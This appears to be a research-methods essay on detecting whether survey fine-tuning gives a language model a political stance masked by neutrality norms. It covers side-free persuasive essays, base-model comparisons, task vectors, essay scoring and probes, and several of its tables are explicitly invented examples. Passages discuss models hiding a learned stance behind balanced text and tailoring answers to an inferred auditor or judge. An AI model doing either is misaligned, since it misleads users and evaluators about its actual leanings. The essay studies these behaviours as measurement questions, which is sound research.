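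The link between prose and survey answers also looks weak in the other direction. GPT-4.1's partisan score on OpinionQA, where higher means further left, was 0.05 before training, 0.01 after the right-leaning training and 0.07 after the left-leaning training. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are small given how visibly the training changed the model's written replies.

Researchers could still use fine-tuning to remove the neutrality pressure in a test of survey training. They could give the starting model and the survey-trained model the same further training on plain opinions about non-political subjects. If Terry is right that such data can teach an assistant to express opinions at all, both models should become more willing to take sides, and any stance learned from the survey items should then appear as a difference between their answers.

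The choice of opinions would need care, because even tastes can be associated with politics. Graham and colleagues trained one model on 100 answers about music from the point of view of a conservative, working-class American who prefers country. The model gave extreme replies to 51% of the open questions. Training on opinions that don't fit one consistent character, with a preference for country in some answers and hip-hop in others, might teach a model to be direct without giving it a political leaning.

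## Asking for persuasive essays

Neutrality norms usually allow one-sided writing when a user asks for it, so a persuasive essay might bring out a learned stance without weakening the norms. Anthropic says in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that it has trained its models on a self-description that rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". Even so, the two Claude models it tested refused only 3% and 5% of requests in a set of political tasks that included persuasive essays.

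Asking a survey-trained model for an essay against closing the town centre to cars won't reveal whether it has a hidden opinion, because the prompt names the side. A model that follows instructions will argue against the closure whatever it learned from the survey items, and so will the starting model. The shift between them will be close to zero whether the opinion is masked or absent.

Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, measured how closely GPT 5.4 mini's texts follow the side a request favours. On a scale from −1 to +1, the texts averaged 0.99 toward urgent climate action when the request favoured it, and 0.37 to 0.50 toward the opposing side when the request favoured that. Chalkidis concludes that such requests mostly measure compliance. Researchers can avoid this problem by letting the model choose a side, or by asking for essays on both sides and comparing them.

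### Letting the model choose

A prompt that doesn't assign a side might read: "Write a persuasive essay on whether the town should close its centre to private cars. Argue for one side only, whichever you choose." Researchers then record the side each essay takes and score any balanced essay as 0. The table gives invented results for 100 essays of each kind, with +1 for essays that oppose the closure, the side the survey training favoured.

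| Request | Model | Support closure | Oppose closure | Neither | Average stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary essay | Starting | 6 | 2 | 92 | −0.04 |
| Ordinary essay | Fine-tuned | 4 | 4 | 92 | 0 |
| Side-free persuasive essay | Starting | 70 | 26 | 4 | −0.44 |
| Side-free persuasive essay | Fine-tuned | 45 | 51 | 4 | +0.06 |

The starting model supported the closure in 70 of 100 persuasive essays, while the fine-tuned model's persuasive essays split almost evenly. Training therefore moved the average by 0.50 toward opposition, or about 3.8 standard errors. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned model would miss this shift and might conclude that the model had learned nothing. In the ordinary essays, the shift is only 0.04, about one standard error. The difference between the two shifts is about 3.4 standard errors, which would support masking. If the opinion were absent rather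 than masked, the fine-tuned model would still have supported the closure in about 70 of its persuasive essays.

There is plenty of evidence on what models write when the request doesn't name a side, but not on what they write after survey fine-tuning. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,916 writing requests from real chat logs, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. It tested eight models on 1,000 of these requests per issue, with five replies to each. Another model sorted the replies into five categories, from wholly favourable to wholly unfavourable, plus refusals. When the request simply named the issue, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's replies fell into a single category on 180 of the 212 issues. That category was favourable or unfavourable on 111 issues and neutral on 69.

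The models date from 2024, but two of the results matter for designing a prompt that doesn't name a side. GPT-4o-mini rarely took a side on the ethics of abortion, so on topics where a model is this guarded, the prompt also has to ask for one-sided writing. On same-sex marriage, the four models shown in the comparison with voters supported legalisation so consistently, averaging 0.91 to 0.95, that survey training toward support could hardly have raised their scores. The death penalty would be a better topic, since the same models averaged about −0.5 and could move in either direction.

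A model's choice of side can also depend on who it expects to read the essay. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, first established four models' usual answers to moral and other subjective questions. They then asked each model which side it would prefer to defend before a judge described as likely to disagree with its usual answers. The models tended to choose the judge's side.

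A prompt that doesn't assign a side should therefore not describe the reader, though a model may still guess the reader's views. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked models which survey answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no information about that person, the models expected the answer that Democrats prefer. Survey training might change this guess without changing the model's own stance. Researchers could check by repeating the request for readers known to support the closure and for readers known to oppose it.

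### Wording that favours a side

A prompt that names no side can still favour one. Chalkidis compared two ways of writing neutral prompts. One inserts a fixed phrase about the topic into a template, as IssueBench does. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote whole prompts in the style of real users. GPT 5.4 mini answered both kinds, and the same three models judged its replies.

On neutral requests for writing about climate change, replies to the template prompts averaged 0.78 toward urgent action, and replies to the generated prompts averaged 0.03. For the war in Ukraine, the averages were 0.68 and 0.01 toward Ukraine's side. Chalkidis attributes most of the difference to the phrases inserted into the templates. One was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which the model seems to have treated as a statement that the problem is severe. Another referred to "the Russian invasion",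 which suggests that Russia was in the wrong. These two topics account for 85% of the difference between the methods on neutral prompts, so many templates may do little harm.

In the town-centre dispute, "Write a persuasive essay about traffic danger in the town centre" strongly steers the model towards arguing for closure, while "Write a persuasive essay about access to the town's shops" steers it towards arguing against. A safer prompt would name both closing the centre and keeping it open, with their order reversed in half the versions.

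Giving the starting model the same prompt removes some of this problem. It does not help if the loaded phrase comes from a survey item used in training, because the phrase might trigger the answer the fine-tuned model learned for that item. The essay prompts should therefore describe the dispute in words that the survey items did not use.

Vague prompts can also produce texts that don't argue for the requested side. Some of the writing templates used wording like "Write a reply to an article about" a position, without making clear what the reply should argue. When Chalkidis used the templates to request writing sympathetic to Israel, the texts averaged only 0.03 in that direction, compared with 0.51 for the generated prompts. A side-free prompt must still make clear that the essay should argue for a side.

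Three people also ranked the generated prompts about as likely as real prompts to have come from a human user, and ranked the templates lower. However, Chalkidis tested only two assistants and used a single model to write the generated prompts.

### Asking for both sides

In the second design, researchers ask each model for essays on both sides, using prompts that are identical except for the side. Because the prompt sets the side, the researchers compare how willingly and how well the model argues each one. The next table is an invented example in which each model receives 100 requests for each side. The last row comes from a judge that reads one essay for each side and picks the better-argued one.

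| Measure | Starting, for closure | Starting, against closure | Fine-tuned, for closure | Fine-tuned, against closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 2% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Essays with unrequested counterarguments | 38% | 36% | 61% | 24% |
| Average length in words | 520 | 510 | 430 | 515 |
| Judge's preference | 51% | 49% | 33% | 67% |

The gap in counterarguments grows from 2 to 37 percentage points, a change of about 3.7 standard errors. The change matters more than the gap, because any writer may find one side of a dispute easier to argue. But survey training can weaken a model's ability to argue the untrained side, as in the experiment by Dierking and colleagues, and this would produce much the same table even if the model had no stance.

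IssueBench offers some evidence that a model's existing lean affects how it argues on request. When asked for a favourable text, GPT-4o-mini gave mostly favourable replies on 167 of the 212 issues. When asked for an unfavourable one, it gave mostly unfavourable replies on 197. But it often added a point for the other side. Röttger and colleagues found that, across issues, the more often its replies to neutral prompts were wholly favourable, the less often it wrote a wholly unfavourable text on request (correlation −0.65). Some of this correlation may come from 25 issues about crimes, such as domestic violence, or hateful ideologies, on which nobody would expect equal treatment.

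Spoken conversations can show a similar difference. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a model was coherent and used evidence when told to argue that feminism had not gone far enough, but it hedged and changed the subject when told to argue that feminism had gone too far. Without instructions to persuade, it still moved people toward "not far enough". The researchers suggest that the instruction to argue "too far" conflicted with the model's existing lean. However, the study covered only one topic, and "too far" may simply have been the harder case to make.

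Argument quality is the least reliable of the four measures. The models in the debate experiment persuaded the judge more often when they defended their usual answers. But when Carro and colleagues had another model compare each debater's arguments directly, it rated the ones against the debater's usual answer higher, especially for clarity and relevance. So a learned stance could make essays for the trained side look better or worse, depending on how researchers define quality. If a model refuses more often or adds more unrequested counterarguments when asked to argue for the untrained side, that is easier to interpret.

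### How evenly current assistants argue

Anthropic's Paired Prompts evaluation is a large matched test with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes. The main measure, even-handedness, is whether the model helps with both requests in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly. The other two measures are how often replies acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses.

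In 2025, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley ran the public version of Anthropic's test on newer models. They also tested Qwen3-14B, a smaller open-weight model, before and after training it to treat political sides alike.

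| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals | Opposing views volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 27% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 82% | 4% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 98% | 0% | 43% |

Grok 4.3's refusals cannot explain most of its low score. If it refused 10% of requests, at most about 20% of pairs contained a refusal, but 47% failed the test. The other failed pairs must have received unequal help. The scores don't show that Grok became much less even-handed between versions 4 and 4.3, because Anthropic tested Grok 4 with a different grader and with its usual system prompt.

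These scores do not show which side a model favours, or whether it favours the same side throughout. They also seem only weakly related to the model's political choices. The researchers had models choose between US policy proposals and placed the results on an axis where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. GPT-5.5 scored 90% for even-handedness but was well to the left, at −8.0. Grok 4.3 was closer to the middle, at +3.0, but far less even-handed. A survey-trained model could likewise pick one side's answers consistently and still argue both sides equally well, so a small gap between matched essays is weak evidence that it has no stance.

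The training experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen on 500 requests to say how good or bad a political position or figure is, rewarding direct help and penalising hedging and refusal. On another 500 requests, which only asked about a topic, they gave the highest reward to useful replies whose slant fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. They combined the two because rewarding balance alone would encourage evasive replies, and the model would be encouraged to argue uncritically for whatever the user wanted if they rewarded only helpfulness.

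After this training, Qwen's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%, while its position on the political axis moved only from −8.1 to −5.0. It learned to help both sides almost equally but kept much of its lean when choosing between policies. It also volunteered opposing views slightly more often, so treating the sides fairly did not require leaving out counterarguments. A model trained this way would be a poor subject for a matched test, because its developers have taught it to close the gap that the test measures.

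The researchers also wrote their own test, which uses 50 pairs of subjects such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.6% for helpfulness when the prompt began "Argue that" but only 38.9% when it began "Tell me how", as in "Tell me how good socialism is." Adding Anthropic's even-handedness instructions as a system prompt made Claude's rhetoric more similar within each pair but lowered its overall helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%. Researchers looking for a hidden stance should therefore ask the model to argue for a position and leave out any system prompt that encourages balance.

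### Judges with their own leanings

Having people rate thousands of essays is expensive, so researchers usually use language models as judges, and these may have political leanings too. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) gave three judges a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced reply. The balanced reply scored an average of +15.5 on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The judges also agreed closely with one another throughout the study, so agreement between judges does not show that they are unbiased.

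If a judge shifts every essay's score by the same amount, the error disappears when researchers compare the fine-tuned model with the starting model. It may not disappear if survey training has made the essays shorter or blunter and the judge reacts to the style. Researchers can check the judge's scores against human ratings, but the two don't always match. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.63 between the average scores of three judge models and the average ratings of three people on 100 replies. This was a demanding test because the researchers deliberately chose replies from the condition in which the judge models agreed least.

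Judges can also disagree about what counts as fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs that both graded, compared with 85% agreement among human raters in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a systematic difference on pairs in which one reply merely acknowledged that the issue was complex. GPT-5 sometimes accepted these pairs, whereas Claude marked them as uneven. Neutrality norms could easily produce that kind of reply on the untrained side, so the choice of judge could determine whether a matched test finds anything.

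Identifying which side an essay takes is much easier than grading its quality. The IssueBench classifier often confused wholly favourable texts with mostly favourable ones, but it almost never mistook a favourable text for an unfavourable one. This is a good reason to prefer the side-free design, which depends mainly on identifying the side.

For the harder judgments, researchers can use a second judge from another developer and hide details that might bias the judges. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of international conflicts, changing the judge did not alter the main conclusions, and hiding the countries' identities barely changed the scores. It would be harder to hide which side an essay about cars takes, because the arguments reveal it, but researchers can still hide which model wrote the essay.

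### Choosing a side without believing in it

The side a model chooses to defend doesn't reliably show what it would otherwise say. In the debate experiment, the models usually chose the judge's side over their own usual answer. A model might also choose a side for shallow reasons, such as having seen more essays on that side in pretraining, just as a student in a debating club may oppose a road closure because that case is easier to argue.

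However, the starting model does the same task, so if opposition is easier to argue or more common in essays, that should affect both models' choices. A consistent shift between them shows that training changed which side the model argues in its essays, whether or not that counts as a belief. To show that the content of the survey answers caused the shift, researchers would still need the copy trained toward the opposite side and prompts that reverse the proposal.

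The size of the shift is harder to interpret. A model that has to choose may pick the same side almost every time because of a very slight preference. Matched essays can help show how strong the preference is. If the fine-tuned model nearly always chooses to oppose the closure but, when asked, argues for it as willingly and as well as against it, the preference may be slight. If it nearly always opposes the closure and also adds far more counterarguments to essays for the closure than the starting model does, the training has probably had a deeper effect on its writing.

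Finding no shift is also informative, provided that nearly all the essays take a side and the starting model leaves room for a shift. Suppose the fine-tuned model picks "oppose" on 95% of survey items but chooses sides in persuasive essays exactly as the starting model does. Neutrality norms could not easily explain this, because the prompt asked for one-sided essays and the model wrote them. It would be more likely that the model learned no opinion for those norms to hide.

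## Testing with base models and with text probabilities

Researchers use role prompts and persuasive essays to try to get past an assistant's neutrality norms. A base model should have few such norms because it has had no assistant training. Instead of having a model write, researchers can also measure the probability it gives to finished essays on each side, or look for a stance in the network's internal activity.

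### Training a base model alongside its assistant

Developers often release a base model together with the assistant they built from it. Researchers could fine-tune both on the same survey data and compare the essays each writes before and after. This is another version of the two-by-two design, because the assistant is under neutrality pressure and the base model is not.

| Base model's essays | Assistant's essays | Most likely explanation |
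|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the trained side | No shift | Masking |
| Shift toward the trained side | Smaller shift | Partial masking |
| Shift toward the trained side | Similar shift | A stance that the assistant expresses openly |
| No shift | No shift | Absence |
| No shift | Shift | Loosened norms, since the base model had none to loosen |

A shift in the base model alone is weaker evidence of masking than the table suggests, because post-training does more than add neutrality. It may also teach the assistant to treat a question with lettered options as a test, separate from anything it writes in its own voice. A base model has no voice of its own, so the same survey items might change everything it writes about traffic but teach the assistant only how to fill in a questionnaire. Only the base model's essays would then shift, even though the assistant had no opinion to mask.

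If neither the base model's essays nor the assistant's shift, there is a stronger case that neutrality norms aren't hiding a learned opinion, because those norms can hardly explain balanced or unchanged essays from a base model that never learned them. This inference holds only if the survey training worked on both models and the base model's essays had room to shift. They probably will have room on a divisive question, since Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models' interview answers matched the real spread of public opinion more closely than assistants' answers did.

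Suh and colleagues already have much of what this test needs. They trained mainly base models, because earlier work had found that these predict survey answers better, and gave the chat version of Llama-2-7B the same training for comparison. But they measured only the probabilities of answer letters, not what either version wrote in free text. Cao and colleagues also compared base and assistant versions of a model, but only on survey answers. Neither comparison can therefore show whether neutrality norms hide learned opinions or the opinions are absent.

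Essays from the models that Suh and colleagues trained would be easy to collect but hard to interpret. The training prompts named groups with opposing views, so the models learned which answers go with which group. Before training, changing the level of education named in the prompt did not consistently move Llama-2-7B's answers toward that group's answers. After training it did, even for four levels that were missing from the training data. If an essay prompt named no group, this training would give the model no particular side to favor. A usable test would train both the base model and the assistant toward one side without naming a group, much as Dierking and colleagues did with everyday choices.

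### Essays from a model that only continues text

A base model doesn't reliably follow requests. If the prompt is "Write an essay on closing the town centre to cars", it may continue with a list of other essay titles, as if the text came from an exam paper. So researchers have to write the start of a document in which an opinion would naturally come next. This could be a newspaper opinion piece with the headline "Should cars leave the town centre?", a byline and the opening words "I believe that", or an interview transcript that breaks off just after a reporter has asked a resident for an opinion.

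Researchers can give the assistant the same opening as the base model, so that a difference between their essays cannot come from different prompts. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) used a similar method with three assistants, starting each reply with "Regarding [issue], I believe that" and letting the model finish it. However, supplying the first words weakens the assistant's neutrality norms by ruling out its usual openings, so researchers would also need ordinary essay requests to see what the norms hide.

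Framing a prompt as an opinion page can also introduce a political slant. Kim and colleagues gave their models the opening "[outlet] reported that" for 400 US news outlets and used the models' internal activity to predict how far left or right human analysts had placed each outlet. The predictions correlated with the analysts' placements at 0.72 to 0.80. A base model is trained on text from the same newspapers, so a headline in the style of a particular paper may determine which side the model's article takes.

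Leaving out the author's name may not help, because the model can invent a byline. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to continue the words "Packing the Supreme Court would be". One continuation called it a disaster for American democracy and added a fake opinion-page byline naming a real commentator. If survey training changes which commentators the model names, the essays will shift too, and it would be hard to tell whether the model had learned an opinion or only changed which authors it imitates. A generic byline such as "by a local resident" gives the model less freedom to choose an author.

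The interview transcript has a different weakness because it resembles the survey training. In the prompts that Suh and colleagues used, a question and answer about the respondent, such as which part of the country they live in, comes before the survey question. A model trained on these prompts may treat an interview as another survey and give the letter of an answer option or answer as a respondent. As with role prompts, researchers should check whether the trained side also appears in other kinds of document, such as letters or speeches.

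### Moving the learned change to the base model

When researchers train both models, they can't be sure that both learned the same thing. They could avoid this problem by training only the assistant and then adding the resulting change in its weights to the base model. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls such a change a task vector, and defines it as the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. Let $B$ be the base model's weights, $A$ the assistant's and $A'$ the assistant's after survey training. The test model is then

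$$B+\lambda\,(A'-A),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. At full strength, with $\lambda=1$, the terms can be rearranged:

$$B+(A'-A)=A'-(A-B).$$

Adding the survey change to the base model therefore gives the same weights as taking the survey-trained assistant and subtracting all the changes made by post-training. This removes the neutrality norms but also the assistant's ability to follow requests, so the researchers would still need an opinion page or a similar opening to get an essay.

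Moving the survey-trained change between the base and chat models is simple when the training uses LoRA, because the change is contained in a small set of additional weights. For example, Suh and colleagues trained additions to only two kinds of matrix in each attention layer, and these matrices have the same size in the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B.

Researchers should first check that the fine-tuning change still shifts survey answers after it is moved to the base model. If it doesn't, the transfer has failed and the essays are not evidence for or against masking. If the base model picks "oppose" far more often than before but writes the same essays, that is good evidence that the assistant has no hidden opinion to mask. If the base model's essays also turn against the closure while the survey-trained assistant's essays stay balanced, masking is more likely.

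Adding weight changes from one model to another often transfers skills. *Chat Vector* (2023) took the difference in weights between an assistant and its base model and added it to models adapted to other languages, to help them follow instructions. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) added a weight change associated with better reasoning to a compatible instruction-tuned model and found that adding it at full strength worked consistently. The change came from two models with the same architecture, starting weights and pretraining.

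Some changes even carry over to a different kind of model. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) added the difference in weights between Qwen2.5-7B's assistant and base versions to Dream-7B, which was built from the same Qwen family but generates text by a different method. Dream-7B's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, rose by 19.4 points.

These experiments moved skills rather than opinions, and none took the change from fine-tuning an assistant and applied it to the base model. The change from survey fine-tuning might depend on features that only post-training created, and would then do little in the base model. *GIFT* (2026) describes a method called Shadow-FT that goes in the opposite direction, fine-tuning a base model and moving the change to its assistant. The assistant gains the new knowledge and keeps its earlier alignment. *GIFT*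 itself uses the assistant's confidence in each token to guide the base model's training so that the change fits the assistant better. This suggests that a change made in one model does not automatically fit the other.

Researchers could also test for masking by working in Shadow-FT's direction, from base model to assistant. They would train the base model on the survey items, check whether its essays shift, and then transfer the change to the assistant. If the assistant's neutrality norms mask a learned opinion, it should choose the trained side on survey items but still write balanced essays. If there is no opinion to mask, the base model's essays should not shift either.

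Researchers could get further evidence by subtracting post-training in stages, using the weights $A'-\mu(A-B)$. Setting $\mu$ to 0 leaves the survey-trained assistant unchanged, and setting it to 1 removes post-training completely. If neutrality norms hide a learned stance, the essays should move toward the trained side as $\mu$ rises, and move further than essays from the starting assistant with the same share removed. A model missing half its post-training may write badly, so researchers would have to check that its essays still make sense.

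### Scoring finished essays

In all the tests so far, the model writes something and a judge decides which side it took. Researchers could instead write the essays themselves and measure the probability each model assigns to them. They would need pairs of essays matched in length, style and quality, with one essay against closing the town centre and one for it.

For an essay $x$ with $N$ tokens, placed after a prompt $q$, a model's average log probability per token is

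$$\ell(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(w_t\mid q,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Dividing by $N$ keeps a longer essay from scoring lower merely because it has more tokens. Let $x^{+}$ be the essay for the trained side, which here opposes the closure, and $x^{-}$ the essay against the trained side. With 0 for the starting model and 1 for the fine-tuned one, the score is

$$D=\big[\ell_1(x^{+})-\ell_1(x^{-})\big]-\big[\ell_0(x^{+})-\ell_0(x^{-})\big].$$

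A positive score means that survey training raised the probability of the trained side's essay relative to the other side's. Direct preference optimization uses almost the same quantity. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and measures both against the starting model.

The table gives invented results for one pair of essays, each 200 tokens long.

| Model | Essay opposing closure | Essay supporting closure | Difference |
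|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | −2.60 | −2.50 | −0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | −2.55 | −2.53 | −0.02 |

The score is −0.02 − (−0.10) = 0.08, so the model has moved toward opposition compared with the starting model. The fine-tuned model still gives the supporting essay a slightly higher probability, so testing only that model would suggest that it leaned toward closure. Since $e^{0.08}$ is about 1.08, a typical token in the opposing essay has become about 8% more probable relative to one in the supporting essay.

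Over all 200 tokens, the log probabilities differ by 16, so the opposing essay has become about nine million times more probable relative to the other. This ratio is large because small changes multiply over the essay's length, and any particular essay is still extremely improbable. The score per token is easier to compare between essays, but it has no natural scale either. Researchers could therefore calculate it for another copy of the model that they have trained directly on essays opposing the closure, and use that as a benchmark.

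One pair is weak evidence, because the fine-tuned model may happen to assign a high probability to a phrase in the opposing essay. If 50 pairs averaged 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error would be 0.028 and the average would be about 2.8 standard errors from zero.

### Why scoring gets past the hedging

In scoring, the researcher supplies a one-sided opening, so the assistant doesn't choose the first words. The probability of each later token depends on the one-sided text before it. The commitment rate no longer matters because every essay takes a side.

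Neutrality norms still affect the probabilities, because assistants rarely begin with a one-sided sentence. Suppose the norms lower the log probability of both first sentences by 12. Each essay's average then falls by 12/200, or 0.06, and the difference between the essays stays the same. If the norms lower one essay's probability more than the other's, subtracting the starting model's difference removes this imbalance too, unless survey training has changed it. Loosened norms should make both essays more probable by similar amounts and leave the score near zero, so this test is good at distinguishing loosened norms from a learned stance.

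Scoring also removes the chance variation that comes from sampling only a few essays. Debevc and colleagues used the same idea for the Political Compass Test, calculating each model's average result from the probabilities of the four answers instead of sampling one. This let them separate the spread of a model's answers to a single prompt from changes in its average across 300 versions of the test. A model's average can still depend on the wording of the prompt, so researchers should score each pair of essays after several different prompts.

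### When the score reflects only words

The opposing essay may have a higher probability because of its vocabulary rather than its argument. An essay against the closure will mention shopkeepers, parking and access more often than one in favour. If survey training has strengthened the link between the town centre and those words, the essay's probability will rise whatever it argues. In the worked example, ten such words that each gained 1.6 in log probability would produce the whole difference of 16.

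The risk is greater when the model is trained on full-sentence answers, because the loss then rewards the words in the chosen option. An essay that repeats those words could become much more probable even if the model has learned nothing more general. When the model is trained to give only an answer letter, the loss does not directly reward any of the words in the question.

Comparing the two models token by token shows where the gain comes from. A gain on "shopkeepers" wherever the word appears would suggest a word association, while a gain on the words that state the conclusion, such as "should stay open", would be better evidence of a stance.

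Paired essays can also separate a stance from the vocabulary usually associated with it. One essay might discuss the shopkeepers' fears at length but conclude that the town should close its centre, while the other discusses clean air and safety but concludes that the streets should stay open. If survey training taught the model to oppose the closure, the second essay should become more probable relative to the first. If it taught only word associations, the first should become more probable relative to the second, even though it supports the closure.

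Even a clean result is weak evidence of how often an assistant would argue for the trained side, because scoring measures what happens after an opening that the assistant might almost never write. A positive score would fit masking if the model's ordinary essays were balanced. The evidence for masking would be stronger if the same model's persuasive essays also moved toward the trained side when the prompt didn't assign a side.

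### Looking for a stance inside the network

A model's activations are the numbers it calculates as it processes a text. Researchers often study them with a probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict a label, such as an author's party, from the activations. If a probe could detect a stance learned from survey fine-tuning while the assistant wrote a balanced essay, that might seem to show that the stance was hidden behind the neutral text.

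Kim and colleagues built probes of this kind for Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. Each prompt asked for a statement by one of 552 US politicians and broke off after "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the output of every attention head, a small unit that draws information from earlier tokens. For each head, they trained a linear probe to predict the politician's score on a standard liberal–conservative scale based on votes in Congress. The best probe for each model ranked politicians outside the training data much as the scale did, with a correlation of about 0.85. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15.

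Kim and colleagues then ran a probe over essays Mistral wrote about immigration and abortion. In the immigration essay, the probe's reading was liberal where the text gave the supporters' case and conservative where it gave the opponents' case. The probe was tracking whichever side the text was presenting. This makes it a poor detector of a hidden stance in a balanced essay, because any model that can describe both sides has to represent both. They checked this pattern only by looking at examples and left a systematic test for later work.

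A probe can also detect a role the model is playing. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) studied models instructed to adopt a liberal or conservative point of view, and found that internal representations matching the persona formed in the second half of the network. If survey training taught a model to answer as a respondent, a probe might detect the respondent's politics rather than the assistant's.

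The choice of label also matters. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues) uses several political dimensions because a single axis can mix up different concepts. Opposition to closing a town centre might come from sympathy for small businesses, dislike of regulation or concern for disabled residents. A probe built from votes in the US Congress could easily miss this opposition.

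### Political neurons

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a network that political fine-tuning changes. They used about 6,000 questions on six topics, expanded from OpinionQA. Each question had a left-leaning and a right-leaning written reply. For each topic, they trained one copy of a model on the left-leaning replies and another on the right-leaning ones. They measured how differently each neuron (a unit in the network's feed-forward layers) responded in the two copies.

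With a cut-off of 5%, about 4.35% of all neurons differed strongly on every topic, and Zhang and colleagues call these general political neurons. Another 0.65% or so were specific to a topic. Nearly nine-tenths of the neurons that passed the cut-off for one topic therefore passed it for all six. Stances on different topics may rely mostly on the same neurons, but some of these neurons may change a lot after any fine-tuning. Repeating the procedure with two non-political styles of writing would help distinguish these possibilities.

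To test whether the neurons affect what a model writes, the researchers copied the neurons' activations from a model trained to lean right into one without that training as it generated text. Copying the general neurons moved the replies to the right on all topics, while copying the topic-specific ones mainly affected replies on their own topic. The pattern held in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

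They also froze the general neurons during fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, their measure of how far the stance spread to other topics fell from an average of 0.63 to 0.42. They describe this as a reduction of about 20%, which seems to be the absolute drop of 0.21; the relative drop is about a third. Most of the spread remained, so it cannot depend entirely on those neurons.

This shows how training on some political questions could change what a model writes about others, but it is not evidence of masking after survey training. The models learned from written replies, not answer letters. The test prompts asked for a reply that reflected a political leaning, and the judge could choose only "left" or "right", so it had to label even a balanced reply as one or the other.

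The method could still be useful for survey-trained models. Researchers could train two copies of a model on opposite answers to the same survey items, then check whether the general political neurons respond differently when the copies read an essay, or only when they choose an answer letter. A difference only at the answer letter would be some evidence that the copies never learned a broader opinion, rather than that neutrality norms were hiding one.

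### A stance that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but it can't show that the model uses that information when writing. Tam trained probes on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet at random, the best probe ranked them correctly about 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam concludes that the model holds more partisan information than it reports, although the two figures measure different things and many tweets contain no hint of party.

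A direction that a probe can read in a model's activations sometimes influences what the model produces. Researchers can test this by changing the activations. Kim and colleagues added the direction found by their probes while the models wrote 1,134 short essays. Stronger additions made the text more conservative or more liberal, with correlations from 0.38 in Vicuna to 0.61 in Llama. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports shifting models' political answers in several languages by altering attention heads.

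The influence depends on where and how researchers intervene. Kim and colleagues found that changing the middle through last layers had almost no effect, although Vicuna's most accurate single probe used layer 24 of 32. The direction may also represent something other than a stance. When Tam pushed Llama toward either party on "Repealing Obamacare would", both continuations opposed repeal, with a quotation from a Democratic senator after the push toward the Democrats and warnings from medical charities after the push toward the Republicans. Removing the direction didn't make the model neutral either, as it still continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care".

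In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Tianyi Zhang (2025) steered a model along directions that probes had found. The effect carried over well to judging whether texts were biased, but less well to simulated voting. Similarly, a change from survey training that controls the choice of "oppose" might have little influence on an essay. In a later thesis with the same main title, Zhang (2026) writes that training on human feedback can produce neutral replies while the underlying representations remain skewed. This is a general form of the masking explanation, but it comes from the thesis's literature review, not its experiments.

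Pushing a model's activations hard enough along a political direction can also create a stance the model didn't have. The two-by-two comparison helps here too. Researchers could give the starting model and the survey-trained model the same balanced essay, so that any difference in their activations comes from the training. They could then remove that difference while the survey-trained model writes persuasive essays with no assigned side. If the shift toward the trained side disappears, the internal change was helping to produce it. If the essays stay the same, the probe has detected a trace of the survey training that doesn't affect these essays.
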